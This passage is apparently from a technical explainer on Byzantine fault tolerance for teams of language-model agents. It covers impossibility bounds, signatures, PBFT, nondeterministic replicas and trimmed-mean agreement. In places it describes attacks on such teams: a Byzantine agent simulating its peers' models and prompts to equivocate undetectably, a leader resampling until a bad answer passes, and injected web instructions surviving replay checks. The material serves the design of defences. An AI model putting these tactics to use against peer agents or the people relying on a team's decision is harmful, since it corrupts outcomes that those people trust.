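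With a second round, the peer that missed a message could tell the others. The difference would stay hidden only if that peer also crashed before it finished telling them. Hiding the difference takes roughly one crash per round, so no algorithm that tolerates f crashes can always finish in f rounds.

The table shows how the requirements grow for Byzantine faults without signatures.

| Faults to tolerate (f) | Members needed (3f + 1) | Connectivity needed (2f + 1) | Rounds needed (f + 1) | Messages per broadcast with OM(f) |
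|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3,609 |

### Algorithms that make random choices

The simple ring proof does not cover randomised algorithms, because an agent that flips coins may decide differently in two runs that look the same to it. But the proof can be adapted to show that these algorithms sometimes fail. Suppose the six programs in the ring make random choices. The three requirements in the ring table contradict each other, so at least one fails in every run. The probabilities of the three failures therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is a third or more. In the matching group of three, the Byzantine agent can produce that failure with the same probability by simulating the rest of the ring with its own random choices. No randomised algorithm can therefore guarantee three agents more than a two-thirds chance of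 success.

In *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, Graham and Yao (1989) found a tighter limit for a commander and two lieutenants with one traitor. The best achievable probability of success is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. A group that must succeed in at least two-thirds of cases therefore has to add members or change the assumptions.

Randomness is more useful for saving time. According to Decentralized Thoughts, randomised algorithms in a synchronous network can reach consensus in an expected time that does not grow with group size. Runs of f + 1 rounds can still occur, but they are exponentially unlikely.

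### What the bound means for learned agents

Like the 1980 proof, the ring proof covers neural networks as well as hand-written rules, even if the agents remember the whole conversation. It assumes only that an agent's program, starting value, received messages and random choices determine its behaviour. A language model meets this condition if its prompt counts as part of its program, so a more capable model or a better prompt cannot make three agents safe against one Byzantine member.

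In the ring proof, the Byzantine agent A writes its messages by running its peers' own programs on other starting values, so B receives exactly what a correct A would send if C were the Byzantine one. Even a perceptive model in B's place could not tell from these messages that A is the liar. This attack is practical with language models, because an attacker with the team's models and prompts could simulate the rest of the ring and send the results.

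A team can avoid the bound only by changing the conditions under which it holds. For example, a shared log that every member reads and none can alter prevents equivocation, as the single judge does in the Six Sigma Agent. The team must then trust the software that keeps the log.

The bound is also a worst-case result. When n is at most 3f, every algorithm fails for some starting values and some Byzantine behaviour, but it may work against other behaviour. A Byzantine member that stays silent or always votes the same way may do no harm. To simulate the ring, an attacker needs to know its peers' programs, and a real attacker may not know them. A team that reaches agreement with a third or more of its members Byzantine therefore does not contradict the theorem.

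A team of 3f + 1 members can reach agreement despite f Byzantine members only if the agents follow a suitable algorithm. Anand and Pappas (2026) make this point about language-model agents in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*. In their experiments, the agents sometimes failed to agree even when fewer than a third of the members were Byzantine.

Anand and Pappas also found that discarding the highest and lowest proposals kept the agents in agreement even when more than a third of them were Byzantine. They explain that their attackers pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and that a subtler attacker could propose values inside the normal range. Their set-up also favoured the defenders by ruling out the equivocation that the ring attack requires, because every agent, Byzantine or not, broadcast a single proposal to all its neighbours each round.

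## What signed messages change

In a synchronous network, the one-third limit depends on a Byzantine agent being able to misquote its peers, which digital signatures prevent. Lamport and colleagues add one assumption to their rules for oral messages: nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed messages without the receiver noticing, and anyone can check whether a signature is genuine. They assume nothing about the signatures of traitors, who may share their keys and sign for one another.

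A signature is a number that the signer computes from the message and a secret key. A faulty agent could produce the right number by chance, so designers can make forgery very unlikely but not impossible. If the faults are random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues think simple arithmetic with a secret number is enough, because a broken processor then does no better than guessing. Protecting against malicious agents requires real cryptography. Signatures stay valid, so a traitor could resend yesterday's signed "attack" order today. To prevent this, the signer adds a sequence number to each order.

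Signatures defeat the ring attack because the Byzantine agent A cannot sign for the peers it simulates. A can still equivocate by signing one message for B and a contradictory one for C, but B and C have proof once they compare the messages.

### Three generals again

With signatures, a commander and two lieutenants can cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander is the traitor. He signs "attack" for Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for Lieutenant 2, and each lieutenant forwards his order to the other. Both now hold the same two orders and apply the same rule, such as obeying the order if there is exactly one and retreating otherwise. They both retreat, and they know the commander is a traitor because only he could have signed both orders. Without signatures, Lieutenant 1 could not tell whether the commander or Lieutenant 2 had lied.

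Now suppose Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and the commander has ordered an attack. Lieutenant 2 can stay silent or invent a "retreat" order, but the invented order lacks the commander's signature, so Lieutenant 1 ignores it and attacks.

Lamport and colleagues call the general algorithm SM(m), for signed messages with up to m traitors. A lieutenant who receives a new order adds his signature and sends it to every lieutenant who has not yet signed it. Relaying stops once the order carries the signatures of the commander and m lieutenants.

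A traitor can also exploit the timing of messages, as Decentralized Thoughts (2019) illustrates with a simplified two-round protocol. The traitorous commander sends nothing in the first round. In the second and last round, he sends a signed "attack" only to Lieutenant 1, who has no time left to pass it on. If Lieutenant 1 accepts the order, he attacks while Lieutenant 2, who has heard nothing, retreats.

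### More signatures in later rounds

Dolev and Strong prevent this with a rule that makes an order harder to accept the later it arrives:

1. In round 1, the commander signs his order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. In round r, a lieutenant accepts an order only if it carries r different signatures, including the commander's.
3. When a lieutenant accepts his first or second distinct order, he adds his signature and sends it to the others in the next round. He ignores any further orders.
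4. After round f + 1, a lieutenant who has accepted exactly one order obeys it. If he has accepted none, or more than one, he follows the default.

The late "attack" now fails, because it reaches Lieutenant 1 in round 2 with only one signature.

To see why the last round is safe, suppose f is 2, so there are three rounds. The commander and Lieutenant 3 are traitors, and Lieutenants 1 and 2 are loyal. The traitors both sign "attack" and send it only to Lieutenant 1. If it arrives in round 2, he accepts it and adds his signature, and Lieutenant 2 receives it in round 3 with the three signatures required in that round. If it arrives in round 3, he rejects it because it has only two signatures. The traitors cannot add a third because both have already signed and the other generals are loyal.

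In general, if a loyal lieutenant accepts an order before the last round, everyone receives it in the next round. An order accepted in the last round carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one belongs to a loyal general, who has already sent the order to everyone. All loyal lieutenants therefore end with the same set of orders, unless the commander has signed more than two. In that case their sets may differ, but each contains at least two orders, so they all follow the default.

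The limit of two relayed orders also reduces the number of messages. With seven generals and a loyal commander, the commander sends 6 messages and each lieutenant relays the order once to the other five, for a total of 36. OM(2) takes 156. Dolev and Strong also gave a version with fewer messages, in which f + 1 lieutenants act as relays and the others send only to them. At least one relay must be loyal, so the order still gets through, but this takes one more round. Their 1983 journal paper gives an algorithm that uses similarly few messages and needs only f + 1 rounds, the minimum.

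Decentralized Thoughts points out that Lamport and colleagues' statement of the SM(m) algorithm does not explicitly require a lieutenant to reject an order that arrives too late for its number of signatures. Lamport and colleagues come close in their later discussion of timeouts, where they give each message a deadline that grows with its number of signatures.

### How many members signatures save

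| Problem | Members needed without signatures | Members needed with signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, synchronous | 3f + 1 | No minimum |
| Consensus with strong validity, synchronous | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 |
| Consensus, partially synchronous | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Broadcast with signed messages requires no minimum proportion of loyal generals, so they need not be a majority. The argument about the last round needs only one loyal signature among f + 1 and doesn't depend on counting votes.

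Even with signed messages, consensus needs a majority of correct agents, because signatures cannot show what value an agent started with. For example, agent A might start with 0 and agent B with 1. If B is Byzantine but behaves like a correct agent that started with 1, strong validity requires A to decide 0. Likewise, if A is Byzantine but behaves like a correct agent that started with 0, B must decide 1. Neither agent can distinguish these cases from one in which both are correct, so two correct agents would decide differently even though no signature was forged. The same argument applies to any group of 2f or fewer agents, since it can be split into two parts of at most f. With 2f + 1 agents, one broadcast per agent followed by a majority vote is enough, because more than half of the values come from correct agents.

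Dwork and colleagues list no such requirement for a synchronous network with signatures, because they assume that a distinguished "general" signs and distributes the starting values. A Byzantine agent then cannot claim a value that the general did not sign. If the general is faulty and signs several values, strong validity imposes no requirement. The problem is in effect broadcast again. A team whose inputs already carry a signature from a common source has the same advantage.

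Under partial synchrony, signatures do not reduce the number of members at all. Dwork and colleagues prove this with three scenarios, shown here for agents A, B and C:

- C has crashed, and A and B start with 0. A must decide 0 without hearing from C.
- A has crashed, and B and C start with 1. C must decide 1 without hearing from A.
- A starts with 0, C starts with 1, and B is Byzantine. The network delays all messages between A and C. B treats A as in the first scenario and C as in the second, so A decides 0 and C decides 1.

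Every signature is genuine, since B signs only its own messages. When the delayed messages arrive, A and C can prove that B equivocated, but they cannot revise their decisions. In a synchronous network, they would have known how long to wait for this evidence before deciding. The full proof replaces the three agents with three groups of at most f members, so no team of 3f or fewer agents can be safe.

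Even in a synchronous network, the guarantee for signed broadcast covers only agents that take part in the rounds. A passive client, which only reads the result afterwards, cannot check when an order arrived because servers cannot prove when they received it. According to Decentralized Thoughts, the Dolev–Strong protocol therefore fails for passive clients once half or more of the servers are Byzantine. A person who reads an AI team's answer after the discussion has ended is a passive client.

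Signatures also reduce the number of links a network needs. A relay can drop a signed message but cannot change it, so one route through correct agents is enough, whereas unsigned messages need a majority of correct routes. Lamport and colleagues proved that signed broadcast works with any number of Byzantine agents if the correct agents can still reach one another without going through Byzantine ones. With f Byzantine agents, a connectivity of f + 1 guarantees this, while unsigned messages need 2f + 1. Four agents connected in a square can tolerate one Byzantine member only if they sign messages. The other three still form a line, so signed broadcast works, though it takes three rounds. With signatures, a broken link counts only as a missing link instead of a faulty agent.

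### Preventing equivocation

Signatures make equivocation provable, but some systems prevent it altogether. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, attribute the need for more than 3f agents to equivocation. They note that more than 2f are enough with a global broadcast channel, on which everyone hears the same message. In a synchronous network, each agent can announce its value on the channel and take the majority of what it hears. All correct agents then count the same votes.

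In the *local broadcast* model, an agent's message reaches all its neighbours identically, as with a short-range radio, but not the rest of the network. Anand and Pappas's experiments with language models used this arrangement. Local broadcast blocks the ring attack on the square of four agents, in which A has to send different messages to B and D. A can still tell both the same lie, and agents that are not A's neighbours still depend on relays, which may also lie.

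Trusted hardware can restrict ordinary messages in a similar way. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues describe two designs in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (2012). Chun and colleagues built A2M (attested append-only memory), a small trusted module that let them run a replicated service with 2f + 1 replicas instead of 3f + 1. Levin and colleagues reduced the trusted part to a secret key and a counter that never decreases. Their module attaches a different counter value to each message, so an agent that sends one peer "go" as message 7 cannot send another peer "wait" as message 7.

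Clement and colleagues proved that preventing equivocation is not enough to reduce the required group size by f members in an asynchronous system, although these designs had suggested it was. Peers must also be able to pass on proof of what someone said, which the paper calls *transferable authentication*. Digital signatures provide this, but codes based on a secret that two agents share do not, because they convince only the recipient.

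Clement and colleagues used *reliable broadcast*, in which either all correct agents accept the same message from a sender or none of them accepts any. Suppose A is the sender, and C hears from B that A sent "wait" but hears nothing from A. A may have crashed after convincing B, so C must eventually accept "wait" too. But A may instead have sent "go", and its message to C may only be late. B would then be lying, but telling everyone the same lie, so banning equivocation would not prevent this. Signatures would, because B could not show C a "wait" signed by A.

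Signatures alone are not enough either. A can sign "go" for B and "wait" for C, and B and C may accept different messages before they compare them. Decentralized Thoughts' *Neither Non-equivocation nor Transferability alone is enough for tolerating minority corruptions* (2021) restates the theorem that, with only one of these two protections, reliable broadcast is impossible when n is 3f or less.

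With both protections, Clement and colleagues can convert any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine faults. The converted protocol needs the same number of agents and messages, though the messages are much longer. Consensus then takes 2f + 1 agents. Each message carries a counter value and a signed record of everything the sender has received and sent. The receiver runs a copy of the sender's program on that record and accepts the message only if the program produces the same output. A Byzantine agent can therefore withhold messages, but receivers accept only messages that a correct agent could have sent. Clement and colleagues say that replaying almost the entire system is not practical, and suggest reusing earlier checks.

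The replay is also harder with language models, because a model that chooses its words at random may answer differently the second time. To reproduce a truthful message, the receiver needs the same model, prompt and random choices. The conversion also treats inputs from outside the system as valid. If a web page contains an attacker's instructions and the model follows them, the replay produces the same manipulated output and the message passes the check.

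In a doctoral thesis, Madsen reaches a similar result with *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that run a program without outside interference. These environments turn Byzantine faults into omission faults in any distributed algorithm. For a language model, such an environment could show which model ran on which input, but the input could still contain an attacker's instructions.

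### What a signature establishes about an AI agent

A valid signature on an AI agent's message shows that someone with the agent's key signed that exact text. It does not show that nobody manipulated the agent into signing it. It also does not show that the text is true, since He and Yu's epistemic faults all carry valid signatures.

Signatures can still help trace a false claim to the agent that introduced it, provided that the agents pass on the original message. Language models tend to summarise messages instead. If B writes "the test passed on two of three machines" and A tells C that B's test passed, B's signature does not cover A's version, so C has only A's word, as it would without signatures. The software around the models can avoid this by attaching B's signed message to every summary of it.

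An agent can equivocate without any intent to deceive. If the software asks a model for its vote once per recipient, random variation may produce "go" for one peer and "wait" for another, and a protocol that expels members for contradicting themselves would expel the agent. Generating the vote once, signing it and sending identical copies prevents this. Signed votes should also have fixed fields for the question, the round and the choice, so that ordinary code can detect a contradiction. Free-text messages such as "go if the weather holds" and "wait for now" may or may not conflict, and asking a language model to judge them adds another possible source of error.

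A language model's response time varies with the length of its output and the load on its servers, so a fixed deadline is often a guess. If correct agents sometimes miss the deadline, the synchronous guarantees no longer apply, and a team that relies on signatures alone needs 3f + 1 members again.

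## Quorum protocols and replicated services

In an asynchronous network, no deterministic consensus algorithm can tolerate even one crash. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that this holds even if the network delivers every message exactly once.

### Staying undecided forever

The outcome is *settled* if the group can end up with only one value, and *open* if it could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on which messages arrive first and whether an agent crashes. The proof shows that the network can keep the outcome open forever.

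At least one starting position must be open, meaning that either outcome is still possible. Suppose A, B and C all start with 0, so they must decide 0. Now change their starting values to 1, one agent at a time, until all three start with 1 and must decide 1. If every position along the way were settled, one of these changes, say the change to B's value, would switch the outcome. But B might crash before it sends anything. A and C would then see the same messages whichever value B had, and would make the same decision. At least one of the two positions must therefore be open.

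While the outcome is open, the network can always deliver a waiting message and keep it open, though it may have to deliver some other messages first. If this were false for some message to B, delivering that message would settle the outcome whenever it arrived. There would then be two moments, one step apart, where delivery at one would settle the outcome on 0 and at the other on 1. If A or C took the step in between, the order of that step and the delivery could not change the outcome, because they affect different agents, so the two outcomes could not differ. If B took the step, B might then fall silent, and A and C would have to decide without knowing whether B had taken that step before receiving the message. But B might only be slow, and its next messages would have to lead to 0 in one case and 1 in the other, which is impossible once A and C have decided.

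The network can therefore deliver every message in turn without the group ever deciding. This can happen even when no agent crashes, because the others must be able to decide without any one slow agent in case it has crashed. Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that does reach consensus if all the crashes happen before the start and a majority of agents are alive.

Their conclusion gives two ways around the result. One is to require termination only with probability 1. Ben-Or published such an algorithm in 1983, in which agents exchange values in rounds and an agent that sees no clear majority flips a coin. Message delays cannot depend on future flips, and eventually enough coins land the same way for the agents to decide. A language model that samples its answers is not deterministic either, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. But a team of such models may still never decide,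 because a model that almost always repeats its first answer provides little randomness.

The other way is to assume partial synchrony, as most practical protocols do.

### Overlapping quorums

If up to f of the n agents may be silent, an agent can wait for at most n − f votes, including its own. A *quorum* is a set of agents large enough to settle a decision. Any two quorums must share at least one correct agent, which votes only once, so that they cannot settle different decisions.

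| Agents (n) | Byzantine agents (f) | Votes an agent can wait for (n − f) | Smallest overlap between two such sets | Must the overlap include a correct agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |

If three of four agents, A, B and C, have voted *go*, then three votes for *wait* would have to include at least two from A, B and C, and at most one of those two can be Byzantine. In general, two quorums of 2f + 1 agents total 4f + 2 members, so with only 3f + 1 agents available they share at least f + 1, one more than the number that can be Byzantine.

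The quorum has to grow with the team. Three votes are enough among four agents, but in a team of five, two sets of three may share only one member, and that member may be Byzantine. A designer who adds a fifth agent must therefore raise the quorum to four, but the team still tolerates only one Byzantine member.

Overlap between quorums protects agreement only if correct agents don't change their votes, and language models often change theirs during a debate. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes how the majority answer can change from one round to the next after agents exchange reasoning, and proposes committing only to answers that remain stable across rounds. In a quorum protocol, ordinary software must record each agent's vote and refuse to send a second one for the same step.

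### Replicated state machines

Most uses of consensus require a long series of decisions. A bank, for example, may keep copies of its accounts on several computers so that the service keeps running if one fails. Suppose an account holds $100 and the bank receives two commands, one to deposit $100 and one to add 10% interest. A computer that handles the deposit first ends with $220, and one that adds the interest first ends with $210.

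*State machine replication* solves this by having the replicas agree on the order of commands, which each replica then executes itself. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes the service as a deterministic state machine, in which the current state and the command determine the next state and the response. Correct replicas that start in the same state and process the same commands in the same order therefore stay identical without voting on results. To its users, the service should look like a single computer that handles one command at a time.

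### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) introduced PBFT, the best-known quorum protocol for Byzantine faults, which was designed for networks like the internet. Two earlier systems had relied on timing for safety, so an attacker could slow down correct machines until the others took them for faulty and expelled them. Slowing machines down is usually easier than breaking into them. PBFT needs timely messages only for liveness.

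It uses 3f + 1 replicas. One of them, the *primary*, proposes the order of commands, and the others are *backups*. With four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, and replica 0 as primary, a command goes through these steps:

1. A client sends the command to the primary.
2. *Pre-prepare*: the primary gives the command a sequence number, say 8, and sends its proposal to the backups. A backup accepts it only if it has not already accepted a different command as number 8 from this primary.
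3. *Prepare*: each backup that accepts tells all the other replicas. A replica is *prepared* once it holds the proposal and two matching prepare messages from different backups, which may include its own.
4. *Commit*: each prepared replica tells all the others that it is prepared. Once a replica has three matching commit messages, including its own, it carries out the command, after all those with lower numbers.
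5. Each replica sends its result to the client, which accepts a result when two replicas have sent the same one.

The prepare step stops a Byzantine primary from giving the same sequence number to two different commands. In a group of four replicas with at most one faulty, a prepared replica knows that three replicas support its command. Any two sets of three share at least one correct replica, and a correct replica won't accept two commands with the same number.

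The commit step protects the decision if the primary changes. Suppose replicas carried out commands as soon as they were prepared. Replica 3 is prepared for command 8 and carries it out, but slow messages keep replicas 1 and 2 from becoming prepared. The others then replace replica 0, the Byzantine primary, when it stops cooperating. If replica 3 is slow to respond, the new primary hears only from 0, 1 and 2, none of which reports command 8, and it assigns number 8 to a different command. Replica 3 now has a different history from the rest. With the commit step, replica 3 would have waited until it knew that at least two correct replicas were prepared. A new primary must hear from three replicas, so at least one of those two would report command 8 to it.

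Backups replace a primary through a *view change*. Each backup starts a timer when it receives a command. If the command is still waiting when the timer runs out, the backup stops accepting the primary's proposals and asks for the next replica in line to take over, including signed proof of every command for which it is prepared. The new primary collects three such messages, counting its own, and proposes the prepared commands again under the same numbers. The backups work out the same list of commands from those messages, so the new primary cannot leave one out undetected.

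View changes provide liveness, but they could also prevent it if they happened too often. A single Byzantine backup cannot force a view change, because that takes requests from at least f + 1 replicas. Replicas take turns as primary, so at most f consecutive primaries can be Byzantine. The replicas double their timeout after each failed view change until it exceeds the actual delay.

| Step | Messages needed with four replicas | Messages needed with seven replicas | What it protects |
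|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Proposal and 2 prepares | Proposal and 4 prepares | Safety under one primary |
| Commit | 3 | 5 | Safety when the primary changes |
| View change | 3 | 5 | Liveness |
| Client accepts a result | 2 | 3 | The client, since at least one correct replica sent the result |

Castro and Liskov built a replicated file system with PBFT and found it only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. They measured this in normal operation, and their software did not yet carry out view changes.

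The protocol guarantees that correct replicas execute commands in the same order, but it doesn't check whether the commands are harmful. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can still write garbage to a shared file, and they limit the damage with access controls. An AI agent that can send commands to a replicated service is also a client, so if an attacker takes it over, every correct replica will carry out its harmful commands.

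Most of PBFT's overhead comes from its all-to-all messages. One command takes 24 messages between four replicas, 84 between seven and 19,800 between a hundred. *PBFT*, a chapter of an online book, describes the later protocol HotStuff as a version of PBFT reworked for linear communication. Replicas in HotStuff send their votes to a leader, which combines them into one certificate and sends that to everyone. The number of messages therefore grows in proportion to the number of replicas, but each decision takes more message delays. A team of four or seven AI agents gains little from this, since generating the answers takes far more resources than sending a few dozen short votes.

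Even experts make mistakes in these protocols. Burgelin and colleagues had AI agents translate consensus protocols into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They reported four previously unpublished safety flaws. They also asked a general-purpose coding agent to improve an existing protocol over 20 rounds. Several of the agent's versions stopped serving clients even though a majority of the replicas were still working.

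### Separating agreement from execution

In PBFT, every replica both votes on the order of commands and carries them out. Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003) gave these jobs to different machines in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*. Agreeing on the order still takes 3f + 1 machines, but carrying out the commands takes only 2f + 1.

The second group can be smaller because its members don't have to agree on the order of commands. They all receive the same commands in the same order, with proof that the first group approved that order, so every correct member computes the same result. A simple majority of matching results is then enough, as in SIFT's two-out-of-three vote. To tolerate two faults, a service needs five copies of the application instead of seven. Yin and colleagues add that having fewer copies helps confidentiality, since each copy is another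 machine that could leak data if it became faulty.

In *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT Execution*, Wood, Singh and colleagues (2011) reduced the number further by running only f + 1 copies in normal operation and starting more after a failure. If f + 1 results match, at least one comes from a correct machine, so the shared result is right.

This division would suit AI teams because ordinary programs could cheaply agree on the order while a few copies of an expensive model did the work. But it works only if correct copies give matching results.

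### Replicas that give different answers

Conventional software also has sources of *non-determinism*. In Castro and Liskov's file system, each file records the time of its last change. If each replica read its own clock, the copies would soon differ. Zhao says in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance for Nondeterministic Applications* that all practical applications contain some non-determinism, but in most software it is confined to a few known places.

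With a language model, nondeterminism can affect every word of the output. Suppose four replicas each ask a model to answer a customer's complaint. One writes "We have approved your refund of $40", another writes "Your $40 refund is approved", and the other two each use different wording. All four replicas are working correctly and their answers are acceptable, but the client is waiting for two identical replies. Asking again does not help, because PBFT replicas resend the reply they have stored.

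The problem gets worse if the replicas keep what they wrote, for example in a memory that the model reads before its next task. Their states then differ, so they may respond differently even to later commands that involve no random choice. PBFT also has replicas compare short digests of their states at regular intervals, and they can process only a limited number of commands beyond the last point at which 2f + 1 digests matched. One different word changes the digest. Castro and Liskov give the example of a comparison every 100 commands and a limit of 200 commands beyond the last match. With those figures, a service whose digests never matched would stop after 200 commands, although no replica was faulty.

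Switching off random sampling helps only if every replica runs the same model on software and hardware that produce numerically identical results. This requirement conflicts with another of Castro and Liskov's recommendations, that replicas should run different implementations so that they do not all fail together. Different language models will rarely return the same paragraph, unlike implementations of a file system, which should all return the same file.

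*Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) describes Sieve, a protocol for programs that occasionally give different results. A leader asks all replicas to run a command provisionally and collects signed digests of 2f + 1 results. If f + 1 of them match the leader's own result, the replicas adopt it. Otherwise they discard the command and undo its effects. Cachin and colleagues say that Sieve does not work for probabilistic functions. If commands produced free text, Sieve would discard almost all of them.

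Restricting the models to short answers such as *approve* or *reject* would produce matches, but a match would be weaker evidence that the answer is correct. If a program is deterministic, any correct replica returns the correct result, so f + 1 matching results are enough. If answers are random, f + 1 matches show only that at least one correct replica gave that answer once. Suppose a team of four replicas has a Byzantine leader, and each of the three correct replicas independently gets a yes-or-no question wrong 5% of the time. The leader can add its own vote to a wrong answer, so it needs only one of the three to be wrong. At least one is wrong in about 14% of cases, so the team can do worse than a single model.

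*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes that replicas agree on meaning instead of exact text. The replicas keep an identical log of evidence, ordered by conventional consensus, and may word their conclusions differently as long as the difference in meaning stays below a limit. Suggested measures of this difference include fixed policy rules, a parser that extracts set fields, a trained classifier, numerical comparison of texts and a human reviewer. He and Yu have tested the idea only in simulation, and they list errors by these checkers as a separate class of fault.

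Votes are also harder to count by similar meaning than by identical text. "Restart the server tonight" and "restart it after the next backup" may each be close enough to "restart it tonight after the backup" but too far from each other. A correct agent that endorsed everything close to its own view could support both, and overlapping quorums would no longer prevent conflicting decisions. Each agent must therefore endorse one specific text per step.

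### Letting one agent choose

The usual remedy is for one replica to make the random choice and the others to adopt it. In Castro and Liskov's file system, the primary attaches a proposed time for the change to the command before the three phases begin, so every replica records the same time. Cachin and colleagues report that the developers of Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform that had included Sieve, redesigned the platform in 2016 around a leader of this kind.

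In a team of language models, one agent, the leader, would generate the text, and the team would agree on it as it would on a command. Differences in how the agents word their answers would then not prevent agreement. But a Byzantine leader can send everyone the same bad text, so the other replicas must check it before they vote. Castro and Liskov require this check to be deterministic and to depend only on the service's state, so that all correct replicas reach the same verdict.

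Cachin and colleagues let the leader attach evidence, such as the random numbers it used, so that the others can repeat the computation or confirm that the result was possible. This is a strong test for a program with only a few acceptable results. But a language model gives some probability to almost any text, so showing that it could have written an answer proves very little. A Byzantine leader could also generate a hundred answers and submit the worst. For cryptographic random numbers, Cachin and colleagues guard against such selection with a *verifiable random function*, which yields a single unpredictable value for each command and a proof that the leader did not choose it. With a language model, the function would limit the leader to one sample, but the others would have to rerun the same model to verify the text, and the sample could still be wrong.

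The remedy therefore works best where an answer is hard to find but easy to check with ordinary code, such as a machine-checked proof or a schedule that must satisfy fixed rules. The checkers for a summary or a plan are usually language models too, and two correct checkers may disagree about the same text, though their verdicts are still simpler to compare than paragraphs.

Suppose a group of four replicas uses such a check, and each correct replica wrongly approves 10% of bad texts and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, independently of the others. A Byzantine leader needs two of the three correct replicas to approve its bad text, which happens in about 3% of cases, compared with 10% for a single checker. If the leader can try ten times with fresh verdicts each time, the chance that a bad text gets through rises to about 25%. When the leader is correct and a Byzantine backup stays silent,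 both other replicas must approve, so 19% of good texts fail at the first attempt. If the replicas share a blind spot, a whole quorum may approve the same bad text, and the protocol will record it as a valid decision.

If the answer is a number, the replicas can avoid depending on the primary's choice. Castro and Liskov describe an extra phase in which the primary collects signed proposals from 2f + 1 replicas and the group agrees on the set. Each replica then computes the same result from the set, such as the median. At most f of the proposals come from Byzantine replicas, so the median lies within the range of values that correct replicas proposed.

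## Discarding extreme values in networks of agents

When the answer is a number, a group may not need exact agreement. The readings of four thermometers on the same boiler can usually differ by a tenth of a degree without harm. In *approximate agreement*, the designer chooses a small tolerance, and the correct agents' final values must differ by no more than that and lie within the range of their starting values. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1985) describes an algorithm for this that needs no relaying, signatures or votes. The agents repeatedly exchange their numbers, discard the most extreme ones and average the rest.

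The group still needs at least 3f + 1 members, but the algorithm is simple, saves messages in larger groups, and has a version for asynchronous networks.

### One round with four agents

Suppose agents A, B and C are correct and hold 10, 12 and 20, while D is Byzantine. A, B and C each send their number to all the other agents, but D sends 0 to A and 100 to B and C. Each correct agent then drops the lowest and highest of the four numbers it has, including its own, and averages the other two.

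| Agent | Numbers on its list | Numbers left after trimming | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 12, 20 | 10, 12 | 11 |
| B | 10, 12, 20, 100 | 12, 20 | 16 |
| C | 10, 12, 20, 100 | 12, 20 | 16 |

The round reduced the span of the correct values from 10 to 5, and they all still lie between 10 and 20. If D keeps sending the same numbers, the next two rounds give 13.5, 16 and 16, then 14.75, 16 and 16.

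D cannot push anyone out of the correct range, because it contributes only one number to each list. If that number is higher than every correct value, it is the highest in the list and the agent drops it. If it remains after trimming, the list contains a correct value at least as high and another at least as low. The same reasoning applies to f Byzantine agents when every agent drops the f highest and f lowest numbers.

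The spread also shrinks no matter what D sends. A's and B's lists differ only in D's entry. After trimming, A has 10 and 12, and B has 12 and 20. The lower numbers differ by 2 and the higher ones by 8. These gaps lie end to end on the number line, and Dolev and colleagues prove that such gaps never overlap, so their total cannot exceed the original spread of 10. Each agent averages its two remaining numbers, so the averages differ by at most half that total, or 5. D's choice of 0 and 100 produces a difference of exactly 5, so D could not have kept the spread any wider.

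With more Byzantine agents, two lists can differ in f places, so each agent averages only the lowest remaining number and every f-th number after it. The number of values it averages is

c = ⌊(n − 2f − 1)/f⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and each round divides the spread by at least c. In the smallest possible group, with 3f + 1 members, c is 2. Extra members speed things up, so seven agents that tolerate one fault divide the spread by 5. Later algorithms that reduce the list, pick a subsequence and take its mean are known as *mean-subsequence-reduced*, or MSR, algorithms.

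An agent must also decide when to stop. It knows how fast the spread shrinks, and its first list includes every correct value, so it can calculate a safe number of rounds from that list's range. Suppose the final values must be within 1 of each other. A's first list ran from 0 to 20, and halving 20 five times gives less than 1, so A stops after five rounds. B and C saw a range of 90 and need seven. When A stops, it marks its last message as final, and the others keep using that number for A. D can prolong the process by sending a huge number in the first round, but even a million extends it to only 20 rounds.

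Seven agents that tolerate two Byzantine members send 42 messages a round. If the values in their first lists span 100, the honest agents' values come within 1 of each other after seven rounds and 294 messages. Exact consensus with OM(2) takes only three rounds but 1,092 messages.

In an asynchronous network, an agent can wait for only n − f numbers. Two agents may then hear from different peers, so their lists can differ in more places, and the algorithm needs more than 5f members. Tolerating one Byzantine agent takes six members instead of four. The algorithm is consistent with the proof that exact consensus is impossible when one agent may crash, because that proof depends on a step that would switch the outcome from 0 to 1, whereas a step here can shift the outcome slightly.

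### Agents that hear only their neighbours

The algorithm assumes that every agent hears from every other, which takes 9,900 messages a round in a team of 100. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a team of language models, each message also adds to the cost of running the models. Agents can make up for missing links by relaying messages along separate routes, but then they need to know something about the network's layout. In a large network of sensors or robots, they may know only their own neighbours.

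If agents repeatedly average their own values with their neighbours' values, a single agent that never changes its value can draw all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, add a filter to this rule and call the result W-MSR, where the W stands for "weighted". In each round, an agent compares its neighbours' values with its own. It drops the f highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than f, and does the same with the lowest of those below. It then averages the remaining values, including its own.

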